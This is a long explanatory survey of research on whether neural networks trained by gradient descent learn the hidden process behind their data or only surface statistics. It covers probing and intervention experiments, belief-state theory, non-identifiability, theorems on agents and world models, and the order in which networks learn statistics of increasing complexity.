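# Do neural networks trained by gradient descent learn the process behind their data or only its surface statistics?

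## What learning the generating process means

Neural networks are the programs behind current language models, image classifiers and game players. Nobody writes their rules by hand. Instead, a training procedure, usually a form of gradient descent, adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs match a set of examples. A network that predicts its data well after training may represent the generating process, meaning the rules and hidden variables that produced the data, such as the rules of a game or a law of motion. Or it may have stored surface statistics, which are correlations among the observed inputs and outputs that predict the data without representing what produced it. Researchers have argued for years about which of the two gradient descent produces, partly because they use the same words for different claims.

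### Networks and how they train

A network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve to get its activation. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5 give a sum of 0.87, which an S-shaped curve turns into an activation of 0.70. Units are arranged in layers. Each layer takes the activations of the one below as its inputs, and the top layer produces the output, which for a predictor is usually a probability for each thing that could come next. The weights stay the same once training ends, but the activations change with every input, so they are where to look for anything the network represents about a particular input.

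The function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, gives a first idea of what "represent" means here. A single unit with a simple cut-off cannot compute it, but a network with a middle layer of two units can. In the textbook solution, the middle layer maps the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which require the same answer, to the same pair of activations.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds the network's weights. It starts with random weights and updates them many thousands or millions of times. For each update, it draws a small sample of the data, measures the network's error on that sample, and computes the slope g of the error with respect to each weight w. It then changes w to w − ηg, a small step in the direction that lowers the error, where η sets the size of the step. Researchers also use the name loosely for related methods such as Adam, which adapts the step size for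 each weight.

For prediction tasks, the error is usually the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to what came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the right continuation gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss depends only on the predictions, not on how the network arrived at them.

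Many of the networks in this literature are transformers, which a 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* calls the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or moves in a game) and computes a list of activations for each token. At every layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. The network computes probabilities for the next token from the activations at the last one.

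### A walker on five positions

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line with positions 1 to 5 and moves one position at each step. At 1 it can only go right, at 5 it can only go left, and anywhere else a coin toss decides. The data record the moves, L and R, but never the position. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) train networks on a nearly identical walker, with a third move for standing still.

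After R R L L the walker stands at 1, and L is impossible. After R R R L L it stands at 2, and L is as likely as R. Both records end in the same four moves, but what can come next differs because the walker's position differs. The position is the state of this process, meaning the facts about it at a given moment that determine what can follow.

A predictor can still improve its predictions without knowing the position. In a long record, R follows L L two times in three, because a third of the time those two steps have brought the walker to the left end. This surface statistic is true and using it lowers the loss, but it gives R a probability of 2/3 after both records above, where the correct probabilities are 1 and 1/2. A longer window helps, but no window of fixed length is always enough to determine the position, because R L repeated any number of times leaves the walker at 1, while the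 same moves with one extra R in front leave it at 2. In a long record, the cross-entropy per move is 0.693 for a predictor that ignores the past, 0.659 for one that uses the last two moves, and 0.520 for one that uses the position, which is the lowest possible.

The walker's position starts at 1, goes up by one for every R, and goes down by one for every L. A network whose activations encoded this running count would have a world model of the walker, meaning an internal representation of the process's states and how they change.

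### Four claims about one network

Someone who says that a network "has learned the walker" may mean that it predicts correctly, that its activations contain the walker's position, that its output depends on that position, or that it keeps using the position when the task or the data change. Papers and public arguments often switch between these claims, though each needs its own evidence.

Correct prediction is the easiest to check. A researcher holds back some records from training and counts how often the network's predictions on them are right, or at least legal. But accuracy alone doesn't show how the network makes its predictions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a lookup table from move sequences to boards would predict tic-tac-toe perfectly, and that it seems unhelpful to credit such a table with a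 model of the game. A table would also work for the walker if the records were short, because there are only 162 possible records of ten moves. There are about 5 × 10²³ possible records of a hundred moves, so a network that correctly predicts new records of that length cannot have memorized them all. It could still be using a collection of heuristics, which are local rules that work on many inputs, instead of the general rule.

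Researchers use probes to test whether the activations contain the position. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations and then tests on records it has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but it may have been just as accessible in the input. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers it directly from the data. The walker's position is 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, which is already a weighted sum of the input, so finding it in a network with a linear probe does not show that training created the representation.

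The same worry applies to language models. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran published probing experiments with fixed word vectors in place of a language model's activations. These vectors record which words tend to occur near each other, and no network processes the text. They predicted the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures with an R² (the share of variation a prediction accounts for) between 0.42 and 0.59. The original experiments, on the language model Llama-2, had reached 0.88 to 0.91. So a good part of what the probes found was available from word associations alone, and a successful probe means little until someone has run such a baseline. The remaining gap is still large. Barenholtz attributes much of it to identifying which person or place a name refers to, because fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries closed most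 of it.

A network can also contain information it never uses. Li and colleagues describe a network whose middle layer has two parts, one of which contains the state, while the later layers take input only from the other. A probe would find the state even though it would have no effect on the output. To rule this out, researchers use an intervention, in which they edit the activations to encode a different state, run the rest of the computation, and check whether the output changes to match the new state. With the walker, one would feed in R R R L L, change the encoded position from 2 to 1, and see whether the probability of L falls to zero. In an early example from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found that one of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative reviews when they fixed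 that unit at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The unit controlled the tone of the text, but other parts of the network mostly determined the next character, so an intervention can show that a state affects the output without showing that it accounts for all of it.

Probes and interventions usually examine a network on tasks and data close to those it was trained on. The remaining claim is about how the network behaves under a distribution shift or on a new task. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the test data. For the walker, the test records might be far longer than any in training. A new task might be to report whether the walker stands left of the middle. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network which has learned the state should favour answers that depend on it, so they train networks a little further on small sets of such answers and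 study how the networks extend these answers to new inputs.

Shifts in the data matter because, without them, a network that relies on a surface statistic can perform as well as one that has learned the generating process. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions. In its training data, photographs with a ruler in them were more often of malignant lesions, and the network came to treat rulers as a sign of malignancy. It did well on photographs like those it had trained on. Another network gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but Quanta Magazine reports that its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. Such a failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the network may never have had the state, or the test may not have made the network use the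 state it had.

### Where the dispute came from

For language models, much of the argument goes back to a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which argued that a system trained only on the form of language, the text itself, cannot learn meaning even in principle. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) grants that this follows almost immediately if meaning is a relation between language and some reality outside it. But the paper adds that the same definition would deny meaning to a translation system with a rich and structured internal model of the world, if the system had built that model from text alone. Bender and Koller's argument can therefore be sound and still leave open whether a network trained only on text represents the process behind its data. The walker's record, for example, is only form, but the walker's position can be worked out from it by counting.

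Philosophers and linguists also responded with arguments about meaning. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Piantadosi and Hill hold that meaning arises from how a system's internal states relate to one another, and that a model can learn these relations from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model could refer to things in the world without having a body. Pavlick thinks the objections are premature until researchers have characterized what the models represent.

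That last reply has to be tested by experiment, and Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested the form-only position directly. They trained a transformer on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language that steers a robot around a grid. In the training text, each program came after five pairs of grids showing the state before and after it ran, but never the states in between. By the end of training, the network wrote a correct program for 92% of new grid pairs. Jin and Rinard also used probes to predict, from the network's activations as it wrote, the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. Overall accuracy was 63% for a linear probe and 82% for the most flexible one.

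Jin and Rinard tested whether the activations could hold only the program text, with the probe having learned to run the program itself. They gave the instructions different meanings and trained new probes to read the states that would then result. If the activations held only the text, the new probes should have done about as well as the originals, but they did worse. This is good evidence that next-token training can make a network represent unobserved states, though in a small artificial world and with a fair amount of error.

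The question's lasting wording comes from Kenneth Li's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* The essay illustrates the question with a crow that sits outside a window, hears two people call out their moves in the board game Othello, and begins to call out legal moves of its own. Someone finds birdseed on the sill laid out like the current board, and when a player rearranges the seeds, the crow's next call fits the new arrangement. Finding the seeds corresponds to a probe and moving them to an intervention. Li reported both for Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, language processing researchers were split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

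Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even a network that tracks states and rules would fall short of human understanding. One of their examples is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer that tests whether a number is prime, using dominoes that spring back up after falling. When it tests 641, one particular domino never falls. Tracking every domino explains this only by the fact that neighbouring dominoes never fell either, whereas a person would say that 641 is prime. Their second example is that a person can check every step of a mathematical proof without knowing why the steps come in that order. The third is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. A person can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits but miss the theory's point if they do not know that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

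The obvious reply is to count "641 is prime" as one of the states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that a framework free to add any abstraction it needs can never be wrong. This objection does not seem to hold for the domino case, because a researcher can name primality in advance, probe for it and fail to find it. Li and colleagues restrict both the state and the probe to simple functions for a similar reason. The Bohr case is stronger, because knowing why someone proposed a theory is different from tracking the system it describes. Gupta and Pruthi do not deny that AI models can understand, but they object to inferring "it understands" from "it has a world model". A network could represent its generating process completely, and that inference could still be unjustified.

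### Why the answers form a scale

Li's title offers two answers, and real networks can fall between them. Mitchell describes how Jacob Andreas of MIT ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A lookup table works only for the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows their future positions relative to one another. A simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were heavier. All but the lookup table represent something about the solar system.

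Li and colleagues think many networks may combine a world model with heuristics, so that the world model explains only part of their behaviour. They also think a world model could be "local", operating only on some inputs, and suspect that no one will find more than this in a general-purpose system. A walker network with a local world model might keep an exact count for thirty moves and then rely on recent moves.

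A network may learn some facts about a process and not others, even when the data would reveal both. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) trained a model on sequences governed by a hidden coefficient that could be inferred from the training input. The model learned to predict the next token, but Vakalis found no trace of the coefficient in any of the internal states tested. Accumulating evidence about the coefficient would have reduced the loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added an output that had to predict the coefficient, the same kind of model did encode it, with the same data and number of training steps. The analysis was exploratory and covered only one artificial environment, but the contrast with the walker is suggestive, because knowing the walker's position removes about a fifth of the loss that remains after using the last two moves.

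A network can also learn a coarser version of the process. Vafa and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a network faithful to the state. It should treat records that lead to the same state alike, such as R L and R R L L, which both end at 1, and it should treat records that lead to different states differently. A network can meet the first requirement and fail the second by merging states that allow the same next moves. For the walker, this means treating 2, 3 and 4 as one state, since both moves are legal at each. The merged state determines which moves are legal now but not which will be legal after the next step, because a step left from 2 reaches the end of the line and a step left from 3 does not. A network that keeps its moves legal through long records must therefore distinguish the three positions somewhere in its computation, but it may still treat them as one when it learns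 something new.

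## What prediction training rewards in theory

Prediction training rewards a network only for lowering its loss, and for simple processes one can calculate which predictors reach the lowest possible loss. A perfect predictor has to track the process's hidden states, but an imperfect one can come very close to the same loss without tracking them. The loss also places no constraint on how a network handles inputs that never occur in the data. Theorems published between 2024 and 2026 add assumptions to narrow the gap between predicting well and learning the process, either about which functions a network tends to learn or about what the trained system can do.

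### What the cross-entropy loss determines

Call everything the network has seen so far the context c. Let p be the true probabilities of what comes next in that context and q the network's probabilities. The average loss over unlimited data is then

Σ P(c) × [H(c) + D(c)], summed over all contexts c.

Here P(c) is how often the context c occurs, and H(c) = −Σ p log p is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the process. D(c) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when q = p. The network can't change P or H, so its loss is lowest when q matches p in every context that occurs. For example, if a 1 comes next with probability 0.7, the average loss is 0.611 for a prediction of 0.7, 0.619 for 0.64, and 0.765 for 0.9.

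The factor P(c) limits this result. A context that never occurs adds nothing to the loss, whatever the network predicts, and a very rare one adds almost nothing. On a finite training set, observed frequencies also replace the true probabilities, so the true grammar of a language may not have the lowest training loss.

### Why an ideal predictor needs a belief state

Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise emits a 0. It then switches states with probability 0.1. Unlike the walker's moves, which reveal its position exactly, these symbols never reveal for certain which state the process is in. An observer can at best keep a belief state, meaning the probabilities of A and B given all the symbols so far.

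Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the updating formula for any process of this kind, known as a hidden Markov model. Let b be the row of current probabilities. Let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. After the symbol x, the new belief is

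b′ = b T(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of the entries of b T(x).

Z is also the probability that the observer should have given to x beforehand, so the same calculation produces the predictions.

For the two-state process, T(1) has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). If the belief b starts at even odds, observing a 1 gives b T(1) = (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives a new belief of (0.74, 0.26). The chance of another 1 is then 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.64. If another 1 comes, the belief in A rises to 0.84 and the chance of a further 1 to about 0.70. After 0, 1, the belief in A is only 0.57 and the chance of a 1 is about 0.54. A table that looks up only the last symbol gives 0.64 in both cases, which is correct on average but too low after 1, 1 and too high after 0, 1.

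The chance of a 1 in this process is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the belief in A. Anyone with the correct prediction can therefore calculate the belief, so a network that always predicts correctly must have computed something equivalent to it.

The link is looser when different beliefs give the same next prediction. Shai and colleagues describe a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0, 1 knows that the random bit comes next. One who sees 1, 0 considers the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to come next. Both observers should therefore give a 1 a probability of one half. But if the next symbol is a 0, the observer who saw 0, 1 can be sure that another 0 follows, while the one who saw 1, 0 can be sure that a 1 does. A network that carries a memory forward has to keep the two cases distinct to make that later prediction.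 A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could in principle wait to distinguish them until the later prediction requires it.

*Computational Mechanics* (1999) proves the general result that causal states, which group all pasts that give the same predictions about the whole future, are the smallest representation consistent with accurate prediction. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) adds that the current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state, so a predictor can update this representation without going back to the full record. Prediction therefore never rewards a distinction between hidden states that makes no difference to any observation. But there can be far more beliefs than hidden states. For example, the two-state process already has eight possible beliefs after three symbols. Shai and colleagues found belief states of such processes in trained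 transformers.

### How little the belief state can be worth

Trained networks do not reach the exact minimum, so it matters how much a belief state lowers the loss. In the two-state process, a predictor that ignores the past has a loss of 0.693 per symbol. Using the last symbol lowers this to 0.651, the last two to 0.638, and the last three to 0.633. Using the full belief state lowers it to about 0.631, and a table of the last four symbols comes within about 0.001 of that.

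*Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) shows a similar result for every hidden Markov model. With n hidden states, a table that predicts the next symbol from roughly the last (log n)/ε symbols comes within ε of the ideal predictor on average, no matter how long past symbols keep affecting future ones. The past affects the future only through the current hidden state, so it can contain at most log n of information about the future. If tables of every length up to (log n)/ε fell short by more than ε, their shortfalls would add up to more than this limit. The bound on table length is often much larger than necessary. For two states and ε = 0.001, it is 693 symbols, but the example needs only four.

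However, the amount of data needed to fill such a table grows exponentially with the length of the window, which makes long tables impractical. The same paper shows that, under an assumption from complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can manage with substantially less data on every such process. Because this limit applies to any efficient learner, it gives no reason to expect networks to find the hidden process instead. Real data may be easier than the worst case. The result is also consistent with Vakalis's network, which left out a hidden coefficient that would barely have lowered its loss.

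### Equal loss, different behaviour

Rules with the same training loss can make different predictions on new inputs. Suppose every training record is either 0 0 0 or 1 1 1, and a network has to predict the third symbol from the first two. It could copy the first symbol, copy the second, or answer 1 only when both are 1. All three rules predict the third symbol perfectly, and more data of this kind would not distinguish them. But after 0 1, which never occurs in training, copying the second symbol gives 1, while the other two rules give 0.

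Now suppose that 0 1 does occur, once in a million records, and that the third symbol then repeats the first. A network that copies the second symbol and gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 on that record. This adds 0.0000046 to its average loss, far too little to notice.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that large language models are in this situation, which statisticians call non-identifiability, meaning that the data do not determine which model is right. They trained a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. In these strings, the counts must match and no a may follow a b. A beginning such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never appears in the training data, but a network could still complete it with matching counts. The transformer did so for 43.7% of such beginnings, averaged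 over 20 training runs, while an untrained one never did.

The loss cannot explain this success. Reizinger and colleagues trained two more types of network with an extra training signal, one with examples that encouraged matching counts in such cases and one with examples that discouraged them. All three types reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they kept the counts equal. Low loss therefore does not guarantee that a network learns the general rule, but the networks trained without the extra signal still followed part of the rule on inputs where nothing rewarded it. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data.

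They also prove a version for rare inputs. In a setting where a perfect predictor can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, they construct a second predictor that has arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first but gives the wrong answer on long prompts of this kind. Two networks that compute exactly the same function can also have different weights, and one may then need much more data than the other to learn something new.

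### Many tasks and a preference for simple functions

When several solutions have the same loss, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it finds. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) analyze a bias toward simple functions. In their setting, the hidden variables are d bits, each +1 or −1. An invertible function maps them to a string of observed bits at least as long, so the observations preserve all the information in the hidden bits. A task is any numerical function of the observed bits, and a network learns the world model if it computes the hidden bits up to a simple transformation.

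Their measure of simplicity is the degree. Any function of such bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of bits, called its Fourier–Walsh transform, and its degree is the number of bits in the largest product. Copying x₁ has degree 1. XOR, which in this notation is x₁x₂ up to sign, has degree 2, as does AND, which is (x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ − 1)/2. When a network computes something in stages, the degrees of the stages add up. In the example with 0 0 0 and 1 1 1, a preference for low degree would rule out the AND solution but would not favor copying one symbol over copying the other.

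For a single task, Zhang and colleagues prove that solving it directly from the observed bits never has a higher degree than computing the hidden bits first. With many tasks, the network can compute the hidden bits once and reuse them for every task. Their theorem guarantees that this has an advantage once the total reduction in degree across tasks exceeds d². With three hidden bits, the total must exceed nine, so five tasks that each drop by two degrees are enough. Zhang and colleagues treat next-token prediction as a large number of tasks learned together, which would give language models this advantage.

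That explains why a network would build some shared representation, but not why it would contain the true hidden bits. Suppose the hidden bits are z₁ and z₂, and a network instead stores z₁ and the product z₁z₂, which loses no information. Reporting z₂ now has degree 2 instead of 1, because the network has to multiply its two stored bits, but reporting z₁z₂ has degree 1 instead of 2. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all functions of the hidden bits are equally likely as tasks, such gains and losses cancel, so every invertible recoding does equally well on average.

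Their main theorem assumes an excess of simple tasks, though a slight one is enough. One first draws a degree k, where every value from 1 to d has some chance, and then draws a task at random from those with degree at most k in the hidden bits. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the solution with the lowest total degree computes the hidden bits themselves, though possibly reordered or with their signs flipped.

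A further theorem shows that using the hidden bits can improve generalization. The training data contain only hidden strings with few −1s, while the test data contain all hidden strings. For certain tasks that the hidden bits make much simpler, the solution that uses them makes no errors, but the lowest-degree direct solution has a mean squared error above 1. Always answering zero would do better, since the right answers are +1 and −1. Zhang and colleagues expect no such benefit when the hidden bits do not simplify the task much, as with predicting the brightness of one pixel.

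These strong conclusions depend on strong assumptions. Every combination of hidden bits must occur, the number of tasks must be unlimited, and the learner must find the exact minimum of the degree. Some tasks must also have degree 1, which gives the network direct information about the hidden bits, though Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this condition is often unnecessary. The restriction to bits weakens the result for numbers, although they regard it as harmless because computers store everything as bits. If a hidden position takes eight bits, the theorem allows the network to recover them in any order and mixed with the bits of other variables.

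The result also depends on the architecture, because a function that is simple to build from a real network's units may not have low degree. Zhang and colleagues prove that recovery still works if the network's building blocks preserve degrees, but that with some others the simplest solution is a complicated scrambling of the hidden bits. A familiar example is the ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. Networks of ReLUs fit a curve such as x² with straight pieces and continue in a straight line beyond the training range. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half the ReLUs with units that square their input or pass it on unchanged, the networks extrapolated polynomials much better. A similar change helped a transformer predict the motion of objects with new speeds and sizes, even though both versions had almost no training error. The experiments were small,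 but they show that two networks can fit the same data equally well and differ in how much of the underlying law they capture.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using assumptions about how the data arise instead of a preference for low-degree functions. It proves that a classifier at the exact optimum of the cross-entropy loss computes the hidden variables, up to a linear transformation, in the layer just before its final classification step. This holds for almost any classification task, but only if the data meet those assumptions.

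### What robust and far-sighted behaviour requires

Other theorems show what a system must have learned to be able to do certain things. For example, hospital records might show that infection and fever usually occur together, but this correlation alone is not enough to determine which causes which. If a new ward gives every patient a drug that lowers fever, infections will be rarer there than in the old ward only if fever causes infection. A doctor who makes good decisions in both wards, without retraining, must know which causes which.

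Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a formal version of this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They measure performance by regret, the gap between a policy's expected result and the best one possible. The shifts they consider are local interventions, which set one variable to a fixed value or transform it without regard to the others, and random mixtures of these. Anyone who knows the best decision under every such shift can, in almost all cases, reconstruct the full causal model of the variables that influence the outcome. The method is to vary the proportions in a mixture of interventions and note where the best decision changes, because these points determine the model's probabilities. If the decisions have a small regret instead of none, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it, and some weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an approximately correct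 causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

Richens and Everitt conclude that robustness requires going beyond surface statistics. Their theorem supports this for robustness as they define it, which means coping with interventions on every variable in the environment. They expect agents that cope with fewer shifts to have learned less. The proof also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classifications. Most importantly, they say that an incentive to learn a causal model does not guarantee that training will produce one. For example, no training method can teach a network whether infection causes fever if the training data fit both answers.

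Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Their agent sees the full state of its surroundings and receives goals of up to n steps, where n is the goal depth. To find the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, they ask the agent to try the action many times and commit in advance to reaching the second state either at most k times or more than k times. They vary k and estimate P from the value at which the agent switches from one option to the other. If P is 0.3 and there are 100 tries, a good agent switches when k is near 30.

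Their bound on the error of the recovered probability is

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where δ is the failure rate, the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. Even with δ = 0.9, a depth of 10,001 brings it down to 0.02. An agent that fails often but can pursue very long goals must therefore have learned its environment accurately.

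An agent that pursues only immediate results need not learn the probabilities that govern its environment. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent acts optimally, its choices place no useful limits on what those probabilities could be. Its choice between two actions shows which is more likely to succeed, but not whether their chances are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 0.5. This result does not apply directly to next-token prediction, although that also covers only one step, because a predictor outputs probabilities rather than a choice, and the cross-entropy loss is lowest only when those probabilities are exact.

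Richens and colleagues also tested the recovery on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate with goal depth at about the rate the theorem gives. This suggests that, at least in small environments, the result does not require competence at every goal.

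The two theorems concern different kinds of knowledge. An agent can reach any goal in a fixed environment if it knows how each action changes the whole state, even if it cannot tell which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. But it needs to know the causal direction to cope with interventions on those variables. Success at many goals in one environment is therefore weaker evidence that an agent has learned the generating process than success under many changes to that environment.

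### Agents that have to remember

Assuming that the agent sees the full state is a serious restriction, because the question about surface statistics arises mostly where the state is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state. The result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Once the agent has committed to one of the two options, it can move at random. Cifuentes concedes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

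*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) states its tests in terms of observations and requires low regret only on average. In each test, the agent bets on whether it will observe some event after a given series of actions. Suppose two histories look the same at the last step, but the event has a probability of 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. An agent whose memory does not distinguish them must bet the same way in both cases, so it loses at least 37.5% of its possible success on average. An agent with low regret on such bets must therefore distinguish the histories.

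Nayebi also proves that perfect bets at even odds do not, in general, reveal the probabilities behind them. In the two-state process, the chance of a 1 is 0.70 after 1, 1 and 0.54 after 0, 1. A 1 is the better bet in both cases, so an agent can merge the two records in memory and still bet perfectly. If it can also choose a lottery with a known 0.6 chance of winning, it has to distinguish the records, because the bet is better after 1, 1 and the lottery is better after 0, 1. With K evenly spaced lotteries and average regret r, the recovered probabilities have a mean squared error of at most 2r + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and no regret, this bound is 0.0025, or a typical error of 0.05. Cross-entropy resembles the lotteries more than the even bets, because it penalizes any departure from the right probability.

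In the earlier work on shifts, the agent knows which version of the environment it is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that has to infer this from experience. They prove that if two versions require different actions at a state that every good policy passes through, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them at that state. Showing that the memory contains the rules of the environment requires a further condition, that the memory is good enough to estimate how well each action would serve a set of test goals, which together probe what happens next. Under that condition, there is a decoder that recovers the local rules from the memory.

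Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with one arm leading up and one down. The agent is told which end to reach, but the up and down controls are swapped in one of the environment's two versions, and the agent can find out which version it is in only by trying them. The researchers trained a network with no memory, one that received the last few steps as input, and two recurrent networks, which carry memory between steps. On the first visit to the fork, a probe could not identify the version from any network's activations. On later visits, the probe stayed at chance for the network without memory but was right 97% to 100% of the time for the other three. A decoder trained on one recurrent network's memory predicted the next position at the fork with a 17% error rate, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome.

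### From ideal behaviour to trained networks

None of these theorems describes SGD. The results on belief states concern perfect predictors, Zhang and colleagues assume a learner that minimizes degree exactly, and the results on agents assume good performance and derive its consequences. A network that performs poorly and has learned very little is consistent with all of them.

ForkWorld shows that the gap can be wide even in a tiny environment. Always choosing the same arm at the fork would succeed half the time, but the network without memory reached its goal in only 19% of trials, often remaining at the fork until time ran out. Networks with memory succeeded in 75% to 88%. A recurrent network that also received the version of the environment as an input succeeded in only 78%, while a simpler network with the same information but no memory succeeded every time. The recurrent network therefore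 had the information it needed, so its failures must have come from the training.

The theorems about agents also establish little about how a network stores what it has learned. Richens and colleagues recover a world model from the agent's choices alone, and they state that this does not show the agent uses such a model, for instance to plan. In principle, a huge table with the right first action for every goal would pass their test. Nayebi proves that two agents which keep only the distinctions their bets require must have equivalent memories, meaning that each memory determines the other. A memory that stores z₁ and z₁z₂ is equivalent to one that stores z₁ and z₂, although z₂ is much easier to read or change in the second. Zhang and colleagues do derive the simpler form, but only for a learner with the right bias, enough tasks and a suitable architecture.

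## The order in which networks learn simple statistics and rules

Researchers have tested networks repeatedly during training to find out what SGD itself produces. Early on, networks mostly use the simplest statistics of their data. Some never get past an easy statistic, because using it leaves little loss to reduce by learning anything else. Others eventually compute the exact rule behind the data, sometimes long after memorizing every training example.

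### Simple statistics come first

In a set of photographs, the first-order statistics are the averages of individual pixels. Pictures of ships, for example, are bluer on average than pictures of horses. The second-order statistics are the covariances, which measure how strongly two pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics describe how three or more pixels vary together, beyond what the pairs determine. Some rules appear only in higher-order statistics. If each record contains two random bits and their XOR, every bit is 1 half the time and any two bits are independent, so only a statistic of all three reveals the rule.

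In text, the order of a statistic is the number of tokens it involves. In a long record of the walker on five positions, L and R are equally common, which is a first-order statistic, and R follows L five times in eight, which is a second-order statistic.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, tested whether networks learn these statistics in order. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained copies with the same starting weights on three imitations of that set. The crudest imitation contained random images that matched each class's averages and covariances but had no higher-order structure. The other two came from image generators and also captured higher-order statistics, one more accurately than the other. They then tested all the networks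 on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the crudest imitation did as well as the one trained on real photographs. The networks trained on the generators' images kept up for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The original network therefore seems to have gained nothing from higher-order statistics in its first 50 steps.

Four other kinds of network learned in the same order. So did a network already trained on a larger image collection, so random starting weights cannot fully explain the order. Refinetti and colleagues derived the order mathematically for a single unit. The unit first separates the classes by the difference between their averages, then corrects for covariances, and then for fourth-order statistics. Its boundary between the classes remains a straight line throughout, so it learns to use more complicated statistics without computing a more complicated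 function. The derivation does not extend even to two-layer networks. For larger networks, the evidence is equal accuracy, but two networks can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks only on real data and testing them on artificial data. This gives more direct evidence of what a normally trained network relies on. In one test, they gave photographs of one class the averages and covariances of another, while changing each picture as little as possible. After 1,024 training steps, one network assigned over 40% of the altered pictures to the class that had supplied the statistics. A network that ignored the alteration would almost never do this. By the end of training, the share was often below 10%, the rate expected from guessing.

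In another test, the artificial images had the low-order statistics of a class and were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy on images with only first-order statistics peaked early, and accuracy on images with second-order statistics peaked later and higher. On some datasets, networks were temporarily more accurate on images with independently drawn pixels than on real photographs.

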